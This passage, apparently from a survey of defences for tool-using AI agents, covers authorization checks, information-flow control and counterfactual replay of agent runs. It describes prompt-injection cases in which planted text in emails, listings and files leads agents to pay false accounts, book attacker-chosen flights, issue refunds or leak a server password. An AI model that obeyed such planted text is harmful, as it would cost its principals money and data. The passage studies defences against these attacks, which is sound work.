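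This is a good reply to the complaint about false alarms, at least when review is quick and accurate. When Ahad and colleagues ran a small test of the reconstructed CausalArmor on honest tasks, it intervened in 18 of 26 decisions, and the rewriting added an average delay of about 2.4 seconds. Most firms could tolerate such a delay before a payment.

But a signal that triggers review has to pick out the right actions. If the Gemma results at a threshold of zero carried over to a firm where one proposed payment in a thousand is unauthorized, the guard would flag about 92% of the unauthorized payments and 73% of the authorized ones. A flag would raise the probability that a payment was unauthorized from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 800. The firm would be reviewing nearly three-quarters of its payments and still missing one unauthorized payment in twelve, so it might as well review them all.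 Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms would let most unauthorized payments skip review, much as happened with AttriGuard's automatic route.

The review also has to use information that the score lacks. If the user asked the agent only to pay this supplier's invoice, and an email states a false account number as fact, neither CausalArmor's rewriting model nor AttriGuard's reviewing model can find out the supplier's real number.

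Asking the user may not help either. Someone who left the account number to the agent probably doesn't know it, and someone who has to confirm most payments will probably stop reading the requests. Telling the user that the firm has never paid this account before would be much more useful than just asking them to confirm the number, because that message depends on a record the email's author could not have changed. Mellafe Zuvic points out that injected text can change the account an agent proposes to pay, but not a separately maintained set of verified accounts that software checks the proposal against.

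## Authorization checks based on permissions and the origin of data

Checking a payment against a list of verified accounts protects it without measuring what influenced the agent. Researchers have extended this idea to tool calls in general by checking whether the principal's permission covers a call and whether each value in the call came from a source allowed to supply it.

A check that looks only at where values came from can approve actions the user didn't authorize. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager". The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory by mistake. The directory is a trusted source, so a check on origin allows the email. In 50 tests of this kind, such a check allowed all 50 wrong calls, while IntentFlow, which also compares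 each value with a record of what the user authorized, allowed none. However, the researchers gave IntentFlow a correct record, so the tests don't cover errors in interpreting the request.

### Planning before reading

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL in 2025. It keeps documents from changing an agent's plan by finishing the plan before anything reads them. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a later system built on CaMeL, explains how it works:

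1. A privileged language model sees the user's request but no outside text. It writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A second, quarantined model reads the documents and extracts the values that the program needs.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It labels each extracted value with where the value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it.

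*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that the quarantined model has no access to tools. An instruction that deceives the model therefore cannot make it act.

In case B, the program would find the supplier's invoice, extract the account number and the amount, and pay. A request on the invoice for $500 for a consultant cannot add a step to the program. In case D, the attacker doesn't need an extra step, because the program stores the false number in the variable meant for the account number. Only the policy on labels can then stop the payment.

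*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a related system from Microsoft called FIDES. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both counts as untrusted. A policy for sending messages can require that only trusted data determine the recipient, while allowing untrusted text in the message. A similar rule requiring a trusted account number for payments would stop case D, but it would also stop case B unless someone had labelled the invoice as trusted.

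FIDES can also limit how much information an untrusted document contributes. If the quarantined model may answer only yes or no, the limit is one bit, which a policy may accept. The text of a web page could then determine whether a message goes to Alice or Bob, but could not redirect it to Carol.

### Isolation as a causal property

Let A now stand for the agent's choice of tool calls, with A = f(U, D, ε) as before. An agent is fully isolated from a document if

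f(u, d, ε) = f(u, d′, ε)

for every request u, every pair of possible documents d and d′, and every value of ε. The choice of action is then the same whatever the document contains. CaMeL gives its plan this property, although the arguments can still depend on documents.

Full isolation is a stronger condition than a document's not having caused an action on one occasion. If no causal path runs from a document to the agent's choice, the document cannot be an actual cause of that choice in any run. The agent with two plans in case C is not isolated from the supplier's email, because without the user's order it would have paid on the supplier's demand. Even so, the email is an unused backup and not a cause of the payment.

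Reruns can show that an agent is not isolated, but they can't show that it is, because nobody can test every possible document, so designers have to build isolation into the system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves such a guarantee for a formal model of agents. If a plan never reclassifies untrusted data as trusted, it will comply with the policy even if an attacker fully controls the model that wrote it. The guarantee depends on developers labelling their sources correctly and putting checks on sensitive tools. Plans are allowed to reclassify data, but this weakens the guarantee, and both attacks that succeeded in the paper's tests relied on it.

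Isolation also applies only after the user makes the request, so a reminder that prompted the request can still be a cause of the payment.

The main drawback is that the agent becomes less useful. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data are. Case B qualifies if the program can pass on the account number without the planner seeing it. Case E does not, because the list determines which calls the agent has to make. The agent can't do what the user asked if its choice of actions is fully isolated from the list.

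### Fixing the permission instead of the plan

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph, which lets the agent read documents and change its plans but isolates its permissions from what it reads. A separate model sees only the user's request and the list of available tools, and produces an authorization graph of the expected tool calls and the permitted sources for each security-critical argument. A checker then compares this graph with a second one that records what the agent actually did.

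In one example, a user wants to book a flight and a hotel, and a hotel listing contains planted text recommending flight code EVIL-123. The agent calls the correct booking tool with that code. The authorization graph allows only flight codes from the flight search results, and EVIL-123 isn't among them, so the checker blocks the booking. The checker looks for the code in the original results rather than the second graph, because the planted text may have influenced the output of the model that built that graph.

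A document can influence which permitted action the agent takes, but it can add to the permitted actions in only two cases. First, the checker, which uses a language model for unclear cases, can make an error. Second, for a request such as "reply to urgent emails", AuthGraph extends the permission after the agent has read the inbox, so the emails can influence the permission, though only within a list of tools fixed in advance.

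Wang and colleagues compared AuthGraph with CaMeL on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. These figures are for agents running on GPT-4o, and the running times are for AgentDojo.

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: honest tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: honest tasks completed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
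| None | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% | 1× |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 9.2× |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 2% | 51% | 1.9× |

Without the check on where arguments came from, 18% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against AuthGraph.

Papers disagree about how useful CaMeL is. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its task performance as comparable to that of other agents. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026), which presents a competing defence, found that CaMeL completed only 31% of honest tasks across the two benchmarks. It adds that AgentDyn's developers reported 0% for CaMeL on open-ended tasks. That result is plausible, because an agent can't plan open-ended tasks before it reads.

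Agent-Sentry needs no hand-written permissions. It learns from earlier benign runs which tools usually follow one another and where their arguments usually come from. If a call is ambiguous, it looks for the argument values in a list from those runs. If that doesn't settle the matter, a language model compares the call with the user's request. This adds an average of only 0.07 seconds per run. But Agent-Sentry enforces resemblance to past behaviour, which is an association, not a causal property. It also relies partly on the agent's own report of where each value came from.

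In its main result, the rules blocked 94.3% of attacks and allowed 95.1% of honest runs on the two benchmarks, but the developers had fitted the rules to those same runs. On runs held back from the fitting, the rules blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of honest runs.

### The five payments, field by field

Suppose the firm's software checks four fields of every proposed payment against the user's permission.

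| Case | Action | Payee | Account number | Amount | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Payment, as requested | The supplier, as requested | Matches the request | $2,400, as requested | Allow |
| B | Payment, as requested | The supplier, as requested | From the invoice, as permitted | From the invoice, as permitted | Allow |
| C | As in case A | As in case A | As in case A | As in case A | Allow |
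| D | Payment, as requested | The supplier, as requested | From an email, which is not a permitted source | From the invoice, as permitted | Block |
| E | On the list | On the list | On the list | On the list | Allow |

The permission check can distinguish cases B, D and E, which have the same structural equation, because it includes what the user left each source to decide.

The decision in case D depends on the wording of the permission. If the permission allows account numbers from any of the supplier's emails, the false number passes the check. The firm could instead require the number to match its own record of the supplier's account, which would stop the theft wherever the false number appeared. IntentFlow uses a similar rule for email addresses. An address must appear in the user's request or match the authorized recipient, and a manually maintained directory translates phrases such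 as "my manager".

The check also ignores any field that the permission doesn't cover. In IntentFlow's main test, 24 of 200 attacks succeeded, all by changing free text such as an email's subject or a file's contents. For a payment, the equivalent would be a misleading memo line.

### Why overdetermination doesn't matter here

In case C, the check approves the payment whether the agent acted on the user's order, the supplier's email or both, because the user's permission covers the payment in each case. Causal scores can differ between these cases, since two sufficient requests can hide each other's effects. But because the permission check would approve the payment even if the agent obeyed only suppliers, it would not reveal that the agent takes orders from people outside the firm.

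*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) deals with overlapping support explicitly. It divides the text an agent reads into benign and anomalous passages. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, ARGUS traces each argument back to the passages that support it. If any of these are anomalous, a language model judges whether the benign passages alone would support the same action. The action must also stay within limits that ARGUS extracted from the user's request at the start. In case C, the payment passes even if ARGUS labels the supplier's email anomalous, because the user's order is enough to support it.

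This resembles part of the NESS test, because the trusted evidence has to be sufficient for the action, whether or not the suspect evidence was also sufficient. But "sufficient" here means that the evidence justifies the action, not that it would make the agent act.

Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on 320 attacks in tasks where the user leaves details for the agent to find. It reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%, and honest task completion fell from 92.5% to 87.5%. Token use rose by 24%. When attackers knew the whole design and rewrote their text to get past it, 5.9% of attacks succeeded.

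Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, expresses the same idea in formal terms. An action is authorized if there is at least one complete justification for it, so an expired approval does no harm when another valid one covers the same action. But software must not assemble a justification from parts of different ones. Compare these two conditions:

- There is one justification for which every required fact holds.
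- For every required fact, there is some justification for which it holds.

An authorization check is safe only if it requires a single approval to be both live and for the current version. Suppose a manager approves version 7 of an invoice. The supplier issues version 8, and the manager approves that too but then withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still live, and the second is for the current version. A program that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version would pay, although no live approval covers version 8.

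### Permissions that run out

A check that allows a payment must also limit how often the agent can make it, or one order could justify paying the same invoice repeatedly. In *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), each approval covers one exact set of arguments in one session and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses. Operators can also issue standing permissions that cap the amount of each payment and the total.

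Only the software that runs the agent can register an approval, so a statement in a document that the user has already approved something has no effect. Unless the operator has permitted a tool in general, the agent therefore cannot use it without a genuine approval or standing permission.

AGATE checks the origin of the data separately. In one example, an agent receives written instructions to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into an internet address record. The value is actually a server password, which anyone who controls the record's domain could then read. The agent may have permission to read the file and update the record, but AGATE can still block the transfer if it recognises the copied value.

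These limits prevent only some duplicate payments. Last week's approval would not cover a second payment today. But if the user has forgotten the first payment and orders another, the new order creates a new permission. AGATE requires further approval when an agent repeats an action on the same target, but it tracks repeats only within a session.

The evidence for AGATE is mixed. It denied at least one action in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, mostly because the agent had legitimately reused text. In a mailbox test, the agent rewrote its arguments after a denial, and AGATE allowed the new call to delete mail. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues did not measure how much AGATE slows a live agent.

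An approval can also become outdated between the check and the action. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for three agent products in which an approval did not work as intended. In 12, the approval did not cover what the agent did. In the other five, it remained in force after the facts it was based on had changed, for example because someone had rewritten an approved script.

He proposes that the system carrying out the action check for a complete, current justification in the same operation that makes the change. The action then depends on the permission at that moment, so withdrawing it just beforehand prevents the action. In one experiment, agents wrote working code but lost permission to publish it. A system that checked only whether the published version had changed accepted all 12 attempts, while a system with the proposed check accepted none. In 11 of 12 runs with the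 proposed check, the agents instead published to a test site, which they had separate permission to do. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds.

### When an approved source is wrong

If an attacker changes the account number on the invoice itself, every field in case B still passes. Wang and colleagues exclude such cases from AuthGraph's scope. In their example, a user asks an agent to invite Alice to a software project using her details from a certain file. An attacker has edited the file, so the agent invites the attacker. The agent uses the same tools and permitted sources as it would if the file were unedited, so a check based only on tools and sources can't detect the attack.

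That much is correct. Wang and colleagues also argue that the attack does not violate the user's authorization, because the user chose to trust the file. This argument is convincing for case E, where the list is the user's only standard. It is less convincing here, because the user asked for Alice and authorized the file only to supply her address, not to replace her with someone else.

Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge a similar weakness in Agent-Sentry, which may miss a fake invoice that looks genuine. Better tracing would not help, since the account number did come from the approved source. The firm needs independent evidence that the number belongs to the supplier.

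### Vague requests and careless approvals

A vague request may not define a permission precisely enough to check. If the user says "pay the bill" and the inbox has three bills, the request doesn't specify which payment is authorized. Sequeira and Iqbal leave such requests out of scope. A check that demands precision can also reject honest requests. Ameur and colleagues tested a simplified check modelled on CaMeL that required every value to appear word for word in the request. It stopped all 50 attacks that used trusted sources, but it also rejected 16 of 50 honest requests because they named a person or a service indirectly.

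An alternative is to ask the user. In another test by Ameur and colleagues, IntentFlow completed only 14 of 30 honest requests when it blocked every service address it could not resolve, but 28 when it asked the user about these addresses. No attack succeeded in either version. However, the researchers assumed that users always answer correctly.

That assumption greatly affects the results. Of the 50 attacks with trusted sources, the version that asks the user for approval did so in 40, and the researchers counted all 40 as blocked. If users had approved every prompt without reading it, all 40 would have succeeded. The version that blocks such calls without asking would have stopped all 50. Costa and colleagues also warn of confirmation fatigue, though they do not measure it.

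If a user approves a payment without reading the details, the approval is still a but-for cause of the payment, since the agent would not have paid without it. But the approval is poor evidence that the account number is right, because the user would have approved any number.

### Signed mandates and standards for agents

Even a careful approval helps little in a dispute if the bank and the seller can't verify it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an agent may buy. An open mandate sets out the user's goals and constraints before the agent has chosen anything. A closed mandate authorizes one finalized purchase. Earlier AP2 documentation called similar records Intent Mandates and Cart Mandates.

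The protocol also separates the purchase from the payment. According to AP2's documentation, the merchant receives a Checkout Mandate, which covers the items and terms. A Payment Mandate authorizes payment with a particular card or other instrument. In the earlier shirt example, the retailer's credential wasn't linked to a particular purchase. A closed mandate would supply that link.

A signature makes later changes to the record detectable, but it doesn't show that the user read the terms or that the seller is honest. When an agent acts under an open mandate, AP2 allows the closed mandate to record the agent's authorization instead of the user's. If a user permits any shirt under $30 and planted text on a web page leads the agent to choose a bad one for $29, the open and closed mandates could both be valid.

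Standards for such records are still in development. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for authentication standards, announced in April that it would work on agent identity and on payments that agents initiate. Its payments work starts from Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the identity group.

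Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, warns that without common standards each payment system could define terms in its own way and set its own security rules. One bank might then read a mandate as permission for a single payment, while another reads the same mandate as permission for several.

The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists delegated authority and the difference between user-initiated and agent-initiated actions among the identity group's subjects. Recording that difference would help a bank decide which permission to look for. But "agent-initiated" could describe both the action of an agent that found a good price by itself and that of an agent that obeyed a stranger's text.

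## Replaying a recorded run to find what caused the outcome

To find out whether an agent was following its user, an email or neither, an investigator can change one step or input in the recorded run and let the agent continue from there. AttriGuard does this for a single step before a tool call goes ahead. After a loss, an investigator has time to rerun everything that followed the changed step, many times.

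### What a model can tell from the transcript

Asking a language model to find the faulty step in the log takes less computation than replaying the run. A common test is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which people marked the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested three recent models on it. With a single prompt, the models identified the exact step in 15–18% of runs. Accuracy rose to 49–53% with the DeFA method, in which the model first maps which steps used which earlier results, then traces how an error spread.

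Scores are higher on a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*. On 300 of its text-based runs, DeFA found the exact step in 76–80%, compared with 68–72% for a single prompt. The benchmark's developers created its failures by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the errors that turned success into failure, so an actual intervention supports each label.

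However, a model may recognise an injected error without tracing its effect on the outcome. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that scores the wording of each step without seeing any other step. It found 95–100% of the faulty steps in two of the benchmark's agent systems from the agents' written reasoning alone. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found only 56–59% in one of those systems. Models fine-tuned on that system's labels scored almost 100%, but they had learned to use the fact that the written reasoning stopped after the injected error. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, these models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

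Accuracy also depends on what the log contains. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with all of the agents' inputs and outputs. The best transcript-reading method found the exact step in 30.3% of these runs, but in only about 19% without the inputs. Letting the method also rerun parts of the system raised accuracy to 33.3%. This small gain is weak evidence against replay, because the reruns only checked steps that the method had already selected by reading.

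For case C, an ordinary log fits several equations, so even a perfect reader would lack the necessary information. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues more generally that reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of a failure from something that merely accompanied it. The paper proposes that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to its history should freeze the run partway through, change only the history the agent sees, and continue the run. It would also accept a less laborious method that someone has validated against such tests. This standard seems right for a dispute over money. A developer looking for a bug can manage with less, because they can test a guess by checking whether the fix works.

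### Changing one step and running the rest

*Causal Agent Replay* treats a run as a structural model in which each action depends on everything before it and on a random draw. The investigator first defines a score for the outcome, such as 1 if the agent issued an improper refund and 0 if not, and then makes one of five changes:

- draw the agent's action again from the same model
- force a particular action
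- replace what a tool returned
- edit the earlier context
- switch to another model from that step on

To test whether an email mattered, the investigator would replace it or edit the context. To find the decisive step, the investigator would redraw the agent's action at each step in turn. The agent then repeats the rest of the run many times, which gives a proportion of bad outcomes with a confidence interval.

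In the main example in *Causal Agent Replay*, a customer-support agent receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund only carried out the earlier decision, so the paper would place the cause at the decision.

Redrawing an early step also makes the agent repeat all its later choices. Even an irrelevant first step can then appear to matter, because the agent gets another chance to decide against the refund. The method therefore uses a point-of-commitment rule. It selects the latest step at which redrawing the action still changes the outcome by an amount that the confidence interval distinguishes from zero, and treats the outcome as committed after that step.

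When steps cause a failure only in combination, redrawing one step at a time cannot divide credit between them, so the method estimates Shapley values. In a synthetic test where two steps both had to go wrong, the estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, close to equal shares of the true total of 0.91. The validation used only small artificial models with known answers, and the demonstrations used simulated tools.

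*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) corrects a step instead of redrawing it. A language model proposes three small corrections, and the step gets a responsibility score of 1 if any of them turns failure into success. The corrections repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across four benchmarks. But only the programming tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs, had software that could execute the corrected run. For the other 354, a model predicted the outcome, which is closer to reading a transcript than to replaying a run.

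A score of 1 also means only that a correction at that step could have prevented the bad outcome. Suppose an email substitutes a false account number at step 2 and the agent pays that account at step 9. Correcting the number at step 9 would prevent the loss, so the payment scores 1 even though the error began at step 2.

### Fresh or original randomness

Mahale uses a four-step run to show how much depends on the randomness in the later steps. Each step produces a 0 or a 1:

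1. An irrelevant step produces either value with equal probability.
2. A retrieval, the decisive step, also produces either value with equal probability.
3. Another irrelevant step does the same.
4. An executing step copies the retrieval's value with probability 0.9 and produces the opposite value otherwise.

The outcome is the average of the retrieval's value and the executing step's value. In the recorded run, both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

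If we redraw the first irrelevant step and rerun everything after it with fresh randomness, the retrieval and the executing step are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the outcome averages 0.5 and the step's score is −0.5. If we redraw the retrieval instead, both are again equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the score is also −0.5. Mahale proves that these two scores are equal for every recorded run of this chain, so no cutoff could separate the irrelevant step from the decisive one.

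The alternative is to reuse the original random draws in all the later steps. Redrawing the first step then does not change the outcome, because the retrieval produces the same 1 as before. Redrawing the retrieval gives 0 half the time, and the executing step copies it, so the outcome still averages 0.5.

| Step redrawn | Score with fresh randomness afterwards | Score with original randomness afterwards |
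|---|---|---|
| First irrelevant step | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Second irrelevant step | −0.05 | 0 |
| Executing step | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The right-hand column describes this particular run. Irrelevant steps always score 0 in it, but the decisive step can score 0 too. In about one run in ten, the executing step produces the opposite of the retrieval's value. Suppose the retrieval gave 1 and the executing step gave 0, for an outcome of 0.5. With the same random draw, changing the retrieval to 0 changes the executing step to 1, and the outcome is still 0.5. More reruns would not help, because the two changes cancel exactly.

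This cancellation occurs because the two values count equally towards the outcome. Mahale finds a nonzero score with any other weighting, though a near-cancellation could still mislead an investigator. A score of zero can also mean that the agent chose the same action every time the investigator redrew it, so the replay never tested what a different action would have done.

### Direct and mediated effects

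We can reveal the hidden effect by holding the executing step's action fixed as well as its randomness. With that action fixed at 0, changing the retrieval from 1 to 0 lowers the outcome from 0.5 to 0. A redrawn retrieval is 0 half the time, so the direct effect of redrawing it is −0.25. The mediated effect, which comes from changing what later steps do, is the total effect minus the direct effect, or 0 − (−0.25) = +0.25. In the first recorded run, where the executing step copied the retrieval, the direct and mediated effects are both −0.25, so the total effect is −0.5.

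Holding a later action fixed is the same operation as freezing a variable under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, so the retrieval is a cause under that definition even in the run where its total effect is 0.

Opposing effects could easily occur in practice. Mahale describes a retrieved document that supports approving a request but also prompts a later check to raise a flag. Suppose an email directly raises the chance of a wrong payment by 30 percentage points, while its odd wording triggers a check that lowers the chance by 20. The total effect is an increase of 10 points, but the effect mediated by the check is a decrease of 20, which makes no sense as a share of the total. Mahale recommends recording both effects with their signs and treating the share as undefined.

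A direct effect may also depend on an implausible continuation. In case D, if we remove the email with the false account number and hold the payment fixed, we have to imagine the agent paying an account whose number it has never seen.

### An email read early and a payment made late

Mahale ran the point-of-commitment rule on 60 runs of the four-step chain, and it identified the executing step every time. In 52 of those runs, the retrieval step had the largest effect under the original randomness. The rule finds where the outcome became inevitable, while comparing effects finds whose action made the difference, and Mahale does not conclude that either method is wrong.

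Both questions arise in case D. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent reads the email with the false account number at 9 a.m. and has a 50% chance of copying the number into its notes. If it doesn't copy the number, it will pay the supplier's usual account. If it does, then at 4 p.m. it has a 90% chance of paying the false account, and otherwise asks the user to confirm the number. In the recorded run, it copied the false number and paid that account.

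| What the investigator changes | Chance that the money still goes to the wrong account |
|---|---|
| Removes the false number from the email | 0% |
| Redraws the decision to copy the number, keeping later randomness | 50% |
| Redraws the payment decision | 90% |

Without the false number, the money would have gone to the supplier. But the agent was not committed until 4 p.m., because it might still have asked the user before then. The first finding matters to a firm that wants its money back from the email's author. A developer can use the second to decide where to require confirmation.

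The point of commitment can move for reasons that have little to do with blame. If the agent always paid the account in its notes, redrawing the payment would change nothing, and the point of commitment would be the copying step instead. Too few reruns can have the same effect, because with ten reruns of the payment decision, there is a 35% chance that the agent pays the wrong account every time, even though it had a real chance of asking. A report that identifies a decisive step should therefore specify the question being answered and the number of reruns.

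In case C, the investigator also has to remove both requests together, because either may be enough alone.

### Restoring the original run

These comparisons assume that the replay would have matched the original run if nobody had changed anything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states from a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed script replaced the language model. They restored five identical copies of each state. The five always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

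The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored it, all 24 states matched the original. The final score was the same in every case, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore ask investigators to replay the unedited run and report how often it matches the original. None of the replay methods they reviewed, including *Causal Agent Replay* and CausalFlow, reports this rate.

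Language models add another source of variation, even when their temperature is set to zero so that they pick the most likely token each time. Mahale cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at this setting produced 80 different answers, because the model's calculations varied slightly with the server's load. With software that removed this dependence, every run produced the same answer.

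Even with the original random numbers, a changed context can alter the agent's choices by accident. To choose a token, a model in effect divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each token, and picks the token whose interval contains a random number. A small change in the probabilities shifts many of the boundaries, so the same number may select an unrelated token. Mahale calculated that when 18% of the probability moved to other tokens, two draws using the same number agreed as little as 0.4% of the time with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The best way of linking the draws gives 82% agreement, but it needs the token probabilities from both runs. These results come from synthetic probabilities, and nobody has yet confirmed them on a language model.

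A firm that can't obtain the probabilities or random numbers can still rerun the edited and unedited versions many times and compare how often each leads to the disputed payment. Like any set of fresh reruns, this supports a general claim and may not show whether the email was decisive in the original run.

### What the record must contain

Each part of a replay depends on information from the original record. Mahale lists 12 requirements, and the table below combines several of them with what is needed to separate the principal's influence from a third party's.

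| What to record | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Every input, who supplied it and which step read it | To remove the email but keep the user's request |
| Every action, in order | To hold the earlier part of the run fixed |
| Model version, settings, serving software and hardware | To avoid differences caused by an update |
| The randomness behind each choice and, if possible, the token probabilities | To separate the effect of the change from a new random draw |
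| Tool results and the outside data they depended on | To avoid using an account list that has since changed |
| Which tools have irreversible effects | To prevent the replay from sending money again |

If inputs are labelled by source, the investigator can also test the effect of the source by keeping an instruction's wording but presenting it as coming from the user instead of the supplier. If the agent then behaves differently, the apparent source affected its choice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which changing only the apparent source of a false statement shifted models' correction rates by 23 to 93 percentage points.

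Editing what the agent read is not always enough. If the agent saved the false account number in the firm's supplier list, the number will still be there after the investigator deletes the email from the history, so the replay has to start from the list as it was before the agent read the email. The changed run may also call a tool that the original run never used. The record has no result for that call, so the investigator must simulate one, which adds an assumption.

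Mahale considers token probabilities the most expensive item to keep, while a way of regenerating the random draws costs nothing if developers build it in from the start. They cannot add it after the event. Mahale's specification is untested, since no provider has tried to comply with it. Even a full record is useful only if it is genuine, and the parties to a dispute may not accept that it is.

### Logging and explanation under the EU AI Act

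The EU AI Act's duty to keep logs and its right to an explanation start at different times. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deferred this duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. For AI in products covered by Annex I, the duty starts on 2 August 2028. The Act will cover most high-risk systems already on the market by the date that applies to them only if their design later changes significantly.

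The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which the European Commission's *Article 86* page places in Chapter IX. The regulation deferred parts of Chapter III but not this right, so it applies from the general start date of 2 August 2026. The deferred parts include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a lender might argue that nobody can use Article 86 until those rules apply. An argument against this is that Article 86 identifies the systems it covers by referring to Annex III.

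People have this right if they face a legal or similarly significant decision based on a high-risk system's output and consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Mahale points out that the right does not cover what caused the system's output. A lender could tell a rejected applicant that its agent had recommended refusal because of low income, without finding out whether the agent had misread a payslip.

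The logging duty may not fill that gap even after December 2027. According to Mahale, the Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. A credit-scoring provider could therefore comply with a log that omits data needed for a replay. A draft European standard on logging may require more. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years but need to keep logs for only six months, so if an applicant complains after a year, the record of the run may be gone even though the system's documentation is still available.

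Mahale notes that Article 73, which has applied since August 2026, comes closer to requiring a causal investigation. After reporting a serious incident, a provider must investigate it. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But the article doesn't specify what records the investigation should use.

These duties are unlikely to help a firm whose agent has paid the wrong account, because Annex III does not list paying suppliers among its uses. If the firm wants a record it can replay, it will have to ask for one in its contract with the agent's provider.

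## Audits when the parties dispute the record

Suppose a firm loses $2,400 as in case D, and a replay indicates that the email caused the loss. The agent's provider, which may owe the firm compensation, kept the log. If the log leaves out a warning that the agent ignored, or contains an approval that the user never gave, the replay will reproduce a run that differs from the real one. An auditor therefore has to know who wrote the record and what it may omit before relying on a causal estimate. Even a sound estimate doesn't settle who was at fault, because a party that did nothing wrong can be a cause of a loss.

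### Records with only one writer

The log of a run usually comes from the agent's harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent several, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the model's reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made, and nothing in those records showed that anything was missing.

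A common safeguard is a hash chain. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it, so a later change to an entry breaks the chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) tested this on a log of 10,000 events. The chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions, missing them only at the last event, because no later entry contains its hash. Publishing a commitment to the hashes of a whole batch of events exposed changes there too. If the log's keeper shows two people different histories that are both internally valid, neither method can detect this fork from a single copy of the log.

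A hash chain also protects only what the harness wrote. Dai and colleagues made one harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28. Even with careful reading, the best of three language models flagged only 49% of altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered ones. Human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

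Keeping a second, separate record made much more difference. Dai and colleagues logged the traffic between harness and model, and the processes the agent started, in a ledger that the harness could not change. They then looked for anything that appeared in only the ledger or only the harness's own record. On runs for which they had fixed the rules in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. For payments, a firm already has a second record, because its bank logs every transfer. The bank's log could expose a payment missing from the agent's log, but it can't show what the agent had read.

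How much independent evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every payment its agent made in March. By the reasoning in Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), one payment by the agent with no match in a complete approval log disproves this. To prove the claim, the auditor needs independent evidence covering every payment, because the firm could have left an unapproved payment out of its own log without disturbing any other entry. If a necessary record is lost, Zhao wants the auditor to report that the claim is undecidable and name the missing record.

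### Signed messages that cite their reasons

*AUDITA*, by Zhixu Du and Yiran Chen, proposes a record designed for disputes among several agents, companies and people. Each message contains its author's identity, its content, references to the earlier messages it acts on, the effect its author intends, and a digital signature. Recipients sign receipts. At regular intervals, the system publishes a commitment to all the messages from that interval, so nobody can later remove one unnoticed.

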